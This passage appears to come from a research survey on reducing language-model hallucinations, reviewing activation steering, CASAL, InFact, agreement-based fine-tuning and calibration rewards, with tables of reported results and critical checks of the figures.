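Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, steered how much doubt a model expresses. They define *verbal uncertainty* as 1 minus the probability a listener would give to a claim after hearing the answer. For example, "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". They measured it by having another model, Llama 3.1 70B, score the doubt in each answer.

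They used questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, three sets of short factual questions, and worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they took the average activation on the questions it answered with the most doubt and subtracted the average on those it answered with the least. Adding the resulting vector, which they call the verbal uncertainty feature, made answers express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. Vectors from the three question sets pointed in similar directions from the middle layers onwards.

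Ji and colleagues found that the doubt a model expressed was only loosely related to its *semantic uncertainty*, which they measured by the semantic entropy of its sampled answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. For many wrong answers, semantic uncertainty was high but the model expressed little doubt.

Ji and colleagues used this mismatch to detect errors by feeding both measures into a logistic regression. Averaged over the three models and three question sets, its AUROC was 72%, compared with 67% for either measure alone. Part of the gain may come from how they count refusals. A refusal is never an error in this test and always expresses a lot of doubt, so a detector can score well by recognizing that the model is about to refuse. Probes can also estimate both measures from the question alone, before the model answers, though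 using these estimates on Llama 3.1 8B lowered the AUROC by 1 to 9 points.

When the detector flags a question, the system steers with a strength of

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

after putting both on the same scale. It sets negative values to 0 and caps large ones, so it can add doubt but never remove it. The table gives averages over the three question sets, before and after steering. A confident wrong answer is one that expresses little doubt.

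| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

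The paper's headline result is that steering reduced confident wrong answers by an average of about 30% in relative terms. Wrong answers of all kinds fell by only about 16%. The rest of the improvement comes from answers that are still wrong but now hedged. Across the four models, steering removed about four wrong answers for each correct one it lost. The abstention prompt on PaLM 2 prevented only two errors for each correct answer it lost, although the models and questions differ too much for a close comparison.

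A control experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from disturbing the model's activations on the questions the detector flags, whatever the direction. Ji and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B, but added random vectors of the same size for those questions. Confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, more than two-fifths of the reduction from the real vector.

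The method is also less precise without sampling. When probes replaced the 10 or more sampled answers per question, confident wrong answers fell only to 26.8%, and the model began to hedge correct answers. The average doubt in its correct PopQA answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only to 0.20 with sampling.

Ji and colleagues trace some of the lost correct answers to extra details in the samples. If several samples agree on the main point but add different details, their semantic entropy is high, and steering can then replace the whole correct answer with a refusal.

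### Training the effect into the weights

Steering at run time requires a program that monitors and adjusts every answer. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, instead train one layer of the model to produce the steered activations itself. Their method has three steps:

1. **Sort the questions.** The model answers each question 10 times. The question counts as known if at least 7 answers are right and as unknown if at least 7 are wrong. The method drops the rest.
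2. **Compute targets.** The vector v is the average activation on unknown questions minus the average on known ones. The target is a + αv for an unknown question and a − αv for a known one, where a is the original activation.
3. **Train.** Part of one layer learns to minimize the squared distance between its output and the target.

The training includes no examples of refusal. It presumably works because chat training has already linked refusal to the activations that unfamiliar questions produce, as the earlier experiments on Gemma 2 suggest.

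The table compares models before and after this training, using questions they had not trained on. The last two rows show a vision-language model's results on questions about pictures.

| Questions | Wrong answers to unknown questions | Refusals of known questions | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% | 95.8% → 90.1% |
| PopQA | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% | 91.1% → 84.3% |
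| Dishes | 72.4% → 33.3% | 13.9% → 25.4% | 76.7% → 90.4% |
| Landmarks | 75.8% → 31.3% | 3.6% → 3.1% | 90.8% → 99% |

Wrong answers fell a lot in every row. Needless refusals changed little for PopQA and landmarks but nearly doubled for dishes. Yang and colleagues say performance on known questions was preserved, which seems too generous for the two text datasets. Their accuracy figure must leave out refusals, since accuracy and the refusal rate add up to more than 100% in several cases. With refusals included, the share of known questions the model answered correctly fell from about 88% to 80% on TriviaQA and from about 75% to 68% on PopQA.

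CASAL's main advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is that it needs less training data. With 640 examples, it matched or beat three standard methods that used 12,800. On TriviaQA, the model trained with CASAL refused 12% of the questions it could answer, compared with 15% to 18% for the other methods, and gave a similar number of wrong answers. CASAL hardly changed scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests.

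Yang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA, tested on a different dataset, EntityQA, and report that wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this drop is doubtful, because the starting error and accuracy given for EntityQA match those for TriviaQA to two decimal places, and another table in the paper gives a different starting accuracy for EntityQA. The final 11.7% may well be right.

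### Directions for confabulation

*Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) looked for a direction in the model's activations that separates recalling facts from making them up. The researchers asked Llama 3 8B about real and invented things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and legal matters. When asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which doesn't exist, the model listed headaches, numbness and other symptoms. When steered away from confabulation, it replied that the condition appeared to be fictional.

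They took the activations from layer 14, just before the model's first word. Their vector is a variant of the difference of averages that changes fewer components of the activation. A classifier trained on the celebrity questions was 91.5% to 99% accurate on the other seven categories. One trained on the medical questions was close to chance on most of the others, so the choice of training examples matters a lot.

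Steering with the celebrity direction also worked in the other categories. Stronger steering led to fewer made-up answers, and at moderate strengths the model still answered most questions about real things. At extreme strengths it denied knowing real things too. Ardoin and colleagues present these results as trends because judging open-ended answers is noisy, and they say the method needs more testing before practical use. Strong steering also made some of the text incoherent, though their vector did this less than one computed as an ordinary difference of averages, for the same reduction in confabulation.

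### Why more doubt does not mean less detail

These three methods change whether a model hedges or refuses, but none aims to change how specific its answer is. For example, a model might know that Mark Bils was born in 1958 but not on which day. Neither Ji and colleagues' system nor CASAL would have it answer just "1958". Its sampled dates would disagree, so Ji and colleagues' system would add doubt and might produce "possibly 22 March 1958" or a refusal. If the answer key accepted only the full date, CASAL would class the question as unknown and train the model to refuse it.

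Ardoin and colleagues' questions couldn't show a change in how specific the model's answers were. They asked about the symptoms of invented disorders, and even a vague description of those would be false, so the right response was always to decline.

Ji and colleagues' results offer some evidence that steering a model toward doubt does not also make its answers coarser. They count an answer as correct if the reference answer implies it, so "1958" should pass when the reference is "1 December 1958". If steering had often replaced wrong exact answers with correct coarse ones, the share of correct answers should have risen, but it fell for every combination of model and question set. Steering may still have produced some correct coarse answers, but too few to offset the correct answers lost elsewhere.

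### What steering specificity would require

A system that steered how specific a model's answers are would need an activation direction that makes answers less specific, an estimate of the model's confidence at each level of detail before it answers, and a rule for setting the steering strength from those estimates. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each.

| Part | What researchers have shown | What is missing |
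|---|---|---|
| Specificity direction | A probe on Pythia can read whether a specific or generic phrase comes next | Evidence that adding a direction makes answers coarser but still correct |
| Confidence before the answer | Miao and Ungar's probe predicts accuracy on the question as a whole | Separate estimates for the day, year and decade |
| Joining rule | Miao and Ungar set a strength for each question to adjust stated confidence | A rule that sets the level of detail |

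No published study seems to have put the parts together, so specificity steering remains an untested proposal as of early December 2026.

The direction could be derived from pairs of correct answers that differ in detail, such as "Victoria" and "a region in Australia". Length is a confound, and Ardoin and colleagues found that activations also encode how long an answer will be, most clearly in the third layer. Mixing dates and places would help, because the less detailed answer can be shorter for dates ("1958" rather than "22 March 1958") and longer for places ("a region in Australia" rather than "Victoria"). Doubt is a second confound, since writers may use vague phrases when they are unsure, so a test should check that steering doesn't just add hedges.

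Even a clean direction might offer little control over how coarse the answer becomes. Doubling the steering strength might turn "1958" into "the 1950s" or into "some time ago". The vector also supplies no facts, so the model must still recall the year. One advantage over penalizing individual tokens is that steering can start before the first word.

A developer could estimate confidence by training a separate probe for each level of detail. The rule could then pick the level with the highest expected utility and look up a steering strength that usually produces it. Miao and Ungar built this kind of lookup for stated confidence. They tried strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions, recorded the average stated confidence at each, and used the resulting curve to find the strength for a given target.

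They steer only a separate call in which the model rates its confidence, so the steering doesn't affect the answer. When they steered a single call that produced both the answer and the confidence rating, accuracy fell as the effect on stated confidence grew. Specificity steering would face this problem because it has to change the answer. It could, however, let the model answer normally and steer a second call that rewords the answer.

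### Steering only when it is needed

The closest working example of a rule for when to steer comes from questions about images. In November 2026, Riedler and colleagues tested three vision-language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on questions such as "What is the man holding?" for pictures with several men. A good response asks which man the user means or describes each one, but the same response would annoy the user if the picture showed only one man.

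Steering alone had little effect. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of the ambiguous questions in one dataset with steering alone, 44% with a prompt that told it to ask when necessary, and 92% with both. But across all models and datasets, the combination produced unnecessary clarifications or lists on 66% of the clear questions.

Riedler and colleagues then added a classifier that uses the activations to predict whether a question is ambiguous. The system steers the model towards the cautious behaviour when the classifier predicts ambiguity and away from it otherwise. Unnecessary cautious responses fell to 17%, while appropriate cautious responses to ambiguous questions fell only from 86% to 74%. The share of all questions handled properly rose from 59% to 77%. On the dataset where the classifier was right 77% of the time, its mistakes caused most of the remaining errors. A system that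 matches detail to confidence would probably depend just as heavily on its confidence estimates.

The direction separated cautious from ordinary responses with at least 99% accuracy in the steered layers, yet steering alone barely worked. Steering may strengthen behaviour the model already tends towards but be poor at creating new behaviour. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small test with 80 questions based on retrieved documents. Steering gave partial control over refusals in instruction-trained models but had no effect on two models without that training, which always answered. Chat models rarely give a broader answer on their own when unsure, so steering specificity may also require a prompt that asks for one.

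Such a prompt would also be the right baseline for steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that prompting controls behaviour better than steering overall. Steering could match prompting for broadly described behaviours but fell further behind as the request became more detailed. "Give the year but not the day" is a fairly detailed request, so steering may do worse than prompting here.

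### Side effects outside the test questions

Steering can look safe on the questions a developer tests and still cause errors elsewhere. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used several methods to steer models with up to 8 billion parameters to trust a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned. The models became better at this, kept their general abilities, and could still answer from memory when there was no passage, but irrelevant passages misled them more often. In the paper's example, the question is who won the 1994 college basketball championship, and the passage says that Kentucky won in 1996. The steered model answers Kentucky, although it had previously given the correct answer, Arkansas.

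The steering had apparently made the models use any passage they were given, relevant or not. Similarly, a specificity vector built from questions that models answer from memory might make them vague even when a supplied document gives the exact date. A test of specificity steering should therefore include questions with the answer supplied, where the model ought to copy a date such as "1 December 1958" in full.

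## Fine-tuning models to match detail to confidence

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. If the examples show the right level of detail, the model can learn to produce it in a single answer, without DRAG's repeated sampling or a program that steers activations. The hard part is choosing which answers to train on.

Suppose the reference data give Mark Bils's date of birth as "1 December 1958", but the model knows only the year. Training on the full date might teach the model that one fact, but it might also teach the model to give full dates for people whose birthdays it never learned. Training on "1958" adds no knowledge, but it teaches the model to give only as much detail as it knows. Ellinger and Groh prefer training targets that the model already supports. They cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on new facts may increase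 fabrication.

### Reference answers as targets

Cohen and colleagues take their training targets from reference data. They are concerned that models can give too little detail. For example, a model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer "the United States" even though it could have named the hospital. Their method, InFact, trains a model to give the most informative answer it can get right and to abstain when it would be wrong.

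The training set had 3,000 questions, each with a hierarchy of correct answers. A third came from GRANOLA-EQ, and the rest came from two sets of questions that each have several correct answers, such as which awards Obama has received. For those questions, the more informative levels of the hierarchy are longer lists, so most of the training questions concern completeness rather than specificity.

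In the first stage, structure tuning, the model answers each question, and its answer determines the target:

- If the answer is correct but not at the finest level, the target is a reference answer one level finer.
- If the answer is already at the finest level, the method skips the question.
- If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know".

A model that answers "1958" for Bils would therefore learn to give a more exact date, and one that answers "22 March 1958" would learn to say "I don't know". Structure tuning never teaches a model to replace a doubtful answer with a less specific one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can teach a model to abstain where its answer was partly correct.

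The second stage gives credit for coarser answers. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes better-rewarded answers more likely, with the reward described earlier: 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The break-even formula for Ellinger and Groh's utility, 1/(1 + G), also applies here, with 1/√j as the credit G for a correct answer:

p = 1 / (1 + 1/√j) = √j / (√j + 1).

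This is 50% at the finest level, 59% at level 2, 63% at level 3 and 75% at level 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a similar reward without levels. The reward subtracts λ for an error, and the break-even confidence is λ/(1 + λ).

The best level is the one with the highest p(1 + 1/√j). Suppose a model is certain of the year, and the year is at level 2. The full date then has a higher expected reward only if the model is more than 85% confident in it. If the hierarchy also includes the month, the year moves to level 3 and the threshold drops to 79%. The reward therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of how many levels to include.

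In principle, this reward teaches a model to match detail to confidence, but reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model tries during training. If a model always gives either a full date or, after structure tuning, "I don't know", it would probably learn to abstain more often without being rewarded for giving just the year, such as "1958".

### Fewer errors, mostly through abstention

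InFact raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GRANOLA-EQ from 61% to 75% and its informativeness from 53 to 64. Across the five models in this test, accuracy rose by 11 to 14 points and informativeness by 9 to 14. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the models declining hard questions, since accuracy counts only the questions they answer. But abstaining earns no credit for informativeness, so the models must also have given more correct information overall.

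Cohen and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary question sets, measuring precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of all questions answered correctly). These two figures determine the shares of wrong answers and abstentions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

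| Question set | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers, share of all questions | No answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 54% → 70% | 54% → 47% | 47% → 20% | 33% |
| PopQA | 39% → 66% | 39% → 36% | 62% → 19% | 45% |
| Natural Questions | 29% → 62% | 29% → 22% | 71% → 13% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA | 35% → 59% | 35% → 26% | 65% → 18% | 56% |
| PIQA | 80% → 87% | 80% → 75% | 20% → 11% | 14% |

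Fine-tuning sharply reduced wrong answers and lost few correct ones. On TriviaQA, the model avoided about four errors for each correct answer it lost. But most of the improvement came from abstention, and the trained model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions in Natural Questions. A prompt with eight worked examples achieved part of the improvement without training, reaching 65% precision and 46% recall on TriviaQA.

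### Whether reference answers teach unsupported detail

One baseline in Cohen and colleagues' study tests this worry fairly directly. They fine-tuned each model on the most specific reference answer to every question, regardless of what the model knew. This did little harm to Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on GRANOLA-EQ rose to about 72%, and its precision changed by less than two points on TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions. However, 3,000 questions is a small training set, and tests without answer hierarchies can't show whether the model replaced a correct year with a wrong full date.

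Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 errors made by models trained with InFact. The original model had also gotten 84% of those questions wrong, so most of the errors weren't new. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's. They suspect that the model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative, which could lead it to add details it is likely to get wrong.

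A study of image classification provides clearer evidence of harm. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to name what a picture shows. The original model was often too generic, answering "dog" for a Samoyed. They compared three kinds of training on 3,000 pictures of birds:

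- Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reach the exact reference label.
- An exact-match reward gave 1 for the reference label, or a correct subtype of it, and 0 for everything else.
- A best-of-ten reward, used in their own method SpeciaRL, gave 1 for any correct answer at least as specific as the best of the model's ten attempts. If every attempt was wrong, it would have rewarded an abstention.

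They then tested the models on pictures of other things.

| Training | Exact label: flowers, food and pets | Wrong: flowers, food and pets | Wrong: cars and aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 67% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Exact-match reward | 57% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Best-of-ten reward | 69% | 15.2% | 14.5% |

On flowers, food and pets, both methods that aimed at the reference label increased errors, while the best-of-ten reward made answers more specific without increasing errors. On cars and aircraft, where exact labels are harder, all three methods roughly doubled the errors. The best-of-ten reward may have done so because one lucky guess in ten is enough to set the standard. If one of ten random birthdays were right, "1958" would earn no reward, and the model would learn to keep guessing. A simpler reward with fixed partial credit for less specific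 labels cut errors on flowers, food and pets to 12.6%, although fewer answers were exact.

### Training on what the model supports

Ellinger and Groh avoid the problem of lucky guesses by requiring broad agreement. They took 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of its most important biographies and asked the four models from their DRAG comparison (LFM, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) when and where each was born and died. They built a separate training set for each model:

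1. **Sample.** The model answers each question 20 times at temperature 1.
2. **Find the shared answer.** The target is the finest date or place that at least 16 of the 20 answers support, whether or not it is true.
3. **Choose abstentions.** If at least 16 answers are usable but no value has enough support, the target is "I don't know". If fewer are usable, the method drops the question.
4. **Rewrite.** A program edits the model's own answers to state the shared value, keeping their wording where possible.

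For example, Qwen said Xi Jinping was born in Fuping, Shaanxi, but he was born in Beijing. All 20 of its samples supported China, so China was the most specific answer with enough support. After training, Qwen answered "the People's Republic of China". Ministral gave Judy Garland's full date of birth correctly in 19 of 20 samples, and it still gives the full date after training.

Counting agreement for authors or companies would require a separate program for each kind of answer, so Ellinger and Groh used the recognition tests described earlier. The training target is the finest reference answer that the model recognizes under three different wordings of the question. This produced only 69 to 85 examples per model, most of them at the coarsest level, and they received 5% of the training weight.

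The training sets reflect how much each model knew. LFM's targets included 89 full dates, while Gemma's included 1,318. "I don't know" made up 22% of LFM's targets for dates and places, 20% of Ministral's, 10% of Qwen's and 2% of Gemma's. Training the two smaller models required only a single consumer graphics card.

### Results on dates and places

The table shows utility multiplied by 100. The "best fixed level" control reduces the original model's answers to one level of detail, such as the year.

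| Model and question type | Original | Best fixed level | DRAG | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | −73.5 | 3.4 | −35.8 | 3.5 |
| Ministral, dates | −23.8 | 15.0 | −32.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen, dates | 20.0 | 29.3 | 36.1 | 37.5 |
| Gemma, dates | −2.6 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 15.5 |
| LFM, places | −34.1 | −7.8 | −34.7 | 9.5 |
| Ministral, places | −12.0 | −4.0 | 16.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen, places | −19.3 | −7.8 | 18.0 | 12.5 |
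| Gemma, places | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

Fine-tuning improved on the original model in every row except Gemma's places. It also beat the best fixed level for the three smaller models, but the test is small, and the gain is clear only for Ministral's dates and for LFM's and Qwen's places. For Qwen's dates, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.3 to 16.4, and for LFM's dates the two scores are practically equal. For Gemma's dates, always giving the year was clearly better than fine-tuning.

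Averaged over all eight rows, fine-tuning scored 16 and DRAG scored 1. Most of that gap comes from LFM and Ministral, which sometimes combined their DRAG samples badly. For Qwen and Gemma alone, DRAG averaged 23.5 and fine-tuning 20.5, and none of the individual differences was clear. But fine-tuning needs only one answer per question, instead of 20 samples and a summary. On places, Gemma scored 33 when prompted to give a broader answer if unsure, which was better than its score with either method.

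The improvement seems to come from the choice of targets. As a control, Ellinger and Groh trained LFM on its own single answers, rewritten in the same way but with their original detail. The resulting model scored slightly below the original model. Training on shared values for the same questions raised utility to 3.5 on dates and 2.1 on places.

### How much of the gain is abstention

Ellinger and Groh report utility with and without a penalty for errors. The difference between the two scores is the error rate, so readers can also calculate how often each model gave no answer.

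| Model and question type | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | 1% → 30% |
| Ministral, dates | 38% → 69% | 61% → 10% | 0% → 20% |
| Qwen, dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 19% | 0% → 10% |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | 2% → 2% |
| LFM, places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | 4% → 44% |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | 0% → 62% |
| Qwen, places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | 0% → 17% |
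| Gemma, places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 1% → 0% |

In most rows, the models replaced errors with a mix of correct answers and abstentions. Gemma came closest to the ideal on dates, where its errors fell by 12 points with no increase in abstentions. But the change was too small, because reducing every date to the year would have made 83% of them correct.

Ministral shows the opposite problem on questions about places. Its utility rose by 17 points, but it gave fewer correct answers than before and declined 62% of the questions. If its original answers had been reduced to the country, 64% would have been correct, yet the fine-tuned model answered only 38% of the questions. It therefore declined at least a quarter of the questions even though its original answer had the right country. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model still seems to abstain far too often.

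A developer can adjust this balance by changing the weight of the "I don't know" examples. In tests with LFM on separate development questions, removing these examples raised accuracy on dates from 64% to 79%, but errors also increased and utility fell from 8.3 to 1.4. Ellinger and Groh gave the examples half weight, which produced the highest utility.

### Less detail when confidence is low

A model could score well on dates just by learning that a year is a safe answer. To check whether the models had learned something more general, Ellinger and Groh tested them on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and 2,654 GRANOLA-EQ questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, relations the training had not covered. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the original model's answer, then compared the least confident quarter of answers with the most confident quarter.

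All four models gave coarser answers more often when confidence was low, on all three question sets. Ellinger and Groh report the size of this effect as an odds ratio, where the odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). With GPT-6 Luna judging the level of detail, the ratio ranged from 1.3 for LFM on SimpleQA to 11.3 for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ. If a model made 10% of its confident answers coarser, it would make 13% of its unconfident answers coarser at a ratio of 1.3 and 56% at a ratio of 11.3.

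Uncertain answers may also start out more detailed, which leaves more room to make them coarser. All 24 ratios remained above 1 after adjusting for the original answer's length and estimated specificity, although four, all on TruthfulQA, were no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that the models learned to connect detail with confidence rather than just becoming vaguer on all answers.

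### When fine-tuning removes useful abstentions

The answers themselves were less impressive. The table shows how the models did on the GRANOLA-EQ relations left out of training.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 7% → 38% | 93% → 48% | 0% → 13% |
| Ministral | 12% → 36% | 88% → 58% | 0% → 5% |
| Qwen | 20% → 53% | 79% → 44% | 1% → 3% |
| Gemma | 25% → 36% | 24% → 61% | 51% → 3% |

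After training, the three smaller models gave more correct answers and made far fewer errors. Before training, LFM named Jean Racine as the author of *Henriade*. Afterward, it answered that the author was French, which is correct because Voltaire wrote it.

Gemma declined to answer about half of these questions before training and almost none afterwards. It gained some correct answers, but its error rate more than doubled. Ellinger and Groh compared each fine-tuned answer with the original under their preference rule, which ranks an abstention above a wrong answer. Fine-tuned Gemma lost 1,103 of these comparisons, and in 916 of those losses it had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer.

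The training questions probably contributed to this. They were about famous people, and Gemma could answer most of them, so very few of its targets were "I don't know". It may have learned to answer nearly every question, and then done the same for questions about obscure books and record labels. A developer could add questions about less famous subjects, so that more of the targets are "I don't know".

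Ellinger and Groh suggest that the 16-of-20 rule may also have been too lenient for Gemma, though they did not retrain the model with a stricter one. Their development data support this for dates, where requiring all 20 samples to agree raised the utility of Gemma's targets from 26 to 36 and reduced the share of questions with targets only from 91% to 86%. Across all the models, however, 16 of 20 gave the best average, so a developer should probably choose the threshold separately for each model.

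Ellinger and Groh also compared the models' answers with generic sentences such as "*Henriade* was written by an author". Fine-tuning raised the share of questions on which the model gave a correct and more specific answer from 20% to 33% for Qwen and from 25% to 32% for Gemma. But the generic sentence still won more comparisons than it lost against all four models, winning 48% against Qwen and 62% to 64% against the others.

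Another 19% of Qwen's comparisons were ties, nearly all because the answer was correct but no more specific than the generic sentence. More than half of Qwen's gain in accuracy on these questions therefore came from answers that gave the reader almost no information. The recognition examples may have encouraged such answers, since 63 of Qwen's 85 were at the coarsest level.

Training on agreement also preserves any error that the samples share. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave Nairobi as the place where the Kenyan leader Jomo Kenyatta died, although he died in Mombasa, and the fine-tuned model repeated the mistake. It also kept the wrong birth year for Harold Urey.

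### Letting the user set the required accuracy

The models above learn one policy for all users. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to follow an accuracy level stated in the prompt, a task they call *factuality-controlled generation*. A user might accept some errors while brainstorming but want every statement in a medical answer to be correct.

The training examples came from biographies written by Mistral 7B. GPT-4 split each biography into separate facts, and Mistral scored each fact with P(True). If too small a share of the facts had support in Wikipedia, a program deleted facts one at a time, starting with the lowest score, until the share reached the required level. GPT-4 then joined the remaining facts into continuous text. The resulting targets therefore depend on Wikipedia as well as on the model's confidence.

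Gong and colleagues made versions of biographies of 450 people at levels from 10% to 100% and fine-tuned Mistral on them. They then tested the model on 183 other people. The table shows the share of biographies that met the required level.

| Required share of correct facts | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
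| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Without training, stating the accuracy level in the prompt didn't help. After training, average accuracy rose with the level requested, and the model included slightly more facts than the untrained one at a given accuracy. But at every level in the table, most biographies still fell short of the requested accuracy. When the model was asked for 100%, about three in four biographies contained at least one unsupported fact. More biographies met the target at 100% than at 90%, perhaps because the model wrote much less when asked for complete accuracy.

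P(True) may have been a poor choice for ranking the facts, since it did worse than chance on biographies in Goren and colleagues' comparison. The method also deletes whole facts, but the same training could use examples in which a program has made doubtful facts less specific instead. Jiang and colleagues' claim rewriter, which was also trained to follow a requested confidence level, makes single claims less specific.

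### Rewarding honest doubt

Several recent methods use reinforcement learning to make a model's expressions of confidence more accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim to make the confidence a model states match its internal confidence, which they estimate from agreement among samples. They call this *faithful calibration*. Unlike ordinary calibration, it requires a model that always repeats the same falsehood to state high confidence.

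In their first stage, the model writes a confidence score after each sentence. For every training question it produces 32 answers, and the training reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward depends mainly on how well the stated scores match agreement among the samples, with smaller parts for correctness, ordinary calibration and format. The model also predicts how well its own scores match. If F is the actual match and F′ the prediction, both between 0 and 1, then

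Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

measures how well the model judged itself. When an answer's match is above average, the training multiplies that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. Among answers with well-matched scores, it therefore favours those the model judged most accurately.

Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested on ten datasets. On their measure, a perfect match scores 1 and always stating the same confidence scores 0.5. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Without the self-judgement term, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen only 0.51. Accuracy also rose, from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen.

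In the second stage, another model turns the scores into words such as "probably". This model is instructed not to add, remove or change any factual claim, so it changes the hedging but not the level of detail. Each sentence has one score, so a low score for "Mark Bils was born on 22 March 1958" would cast doubt on the year as well as the day. The first stage could change how much detail the model gives, but Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

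Other recent rewards also leave the level of detail alone. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use a logarithmic scoring rule that penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence in the confidence a model states alongside its answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models that answer from retrieved documents. For an answer with confidence c, the reward is

2y − 1 − λ(c − y)²,

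where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets the penalty for misplaced confidence. A confident error therefore costs more than a hesitant one. If the model abstains, its reward depends on how reliable its other answers to the same question were.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. If the target is 90%, at least 90% of the answers the model chooses to give should be correct. According to the paper, this behaviour has been difficult to teach, and in earlier work a model's hallucination rate barely changed with the target.

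Giving partial credit for coarser answers, as InFact does, could extend these rewards to levels of detail. The model would also need to produce some coarser answers for training to reinforce. Fine-tuning it on shared answers first, as Ellinger and Groh do, could supply them.
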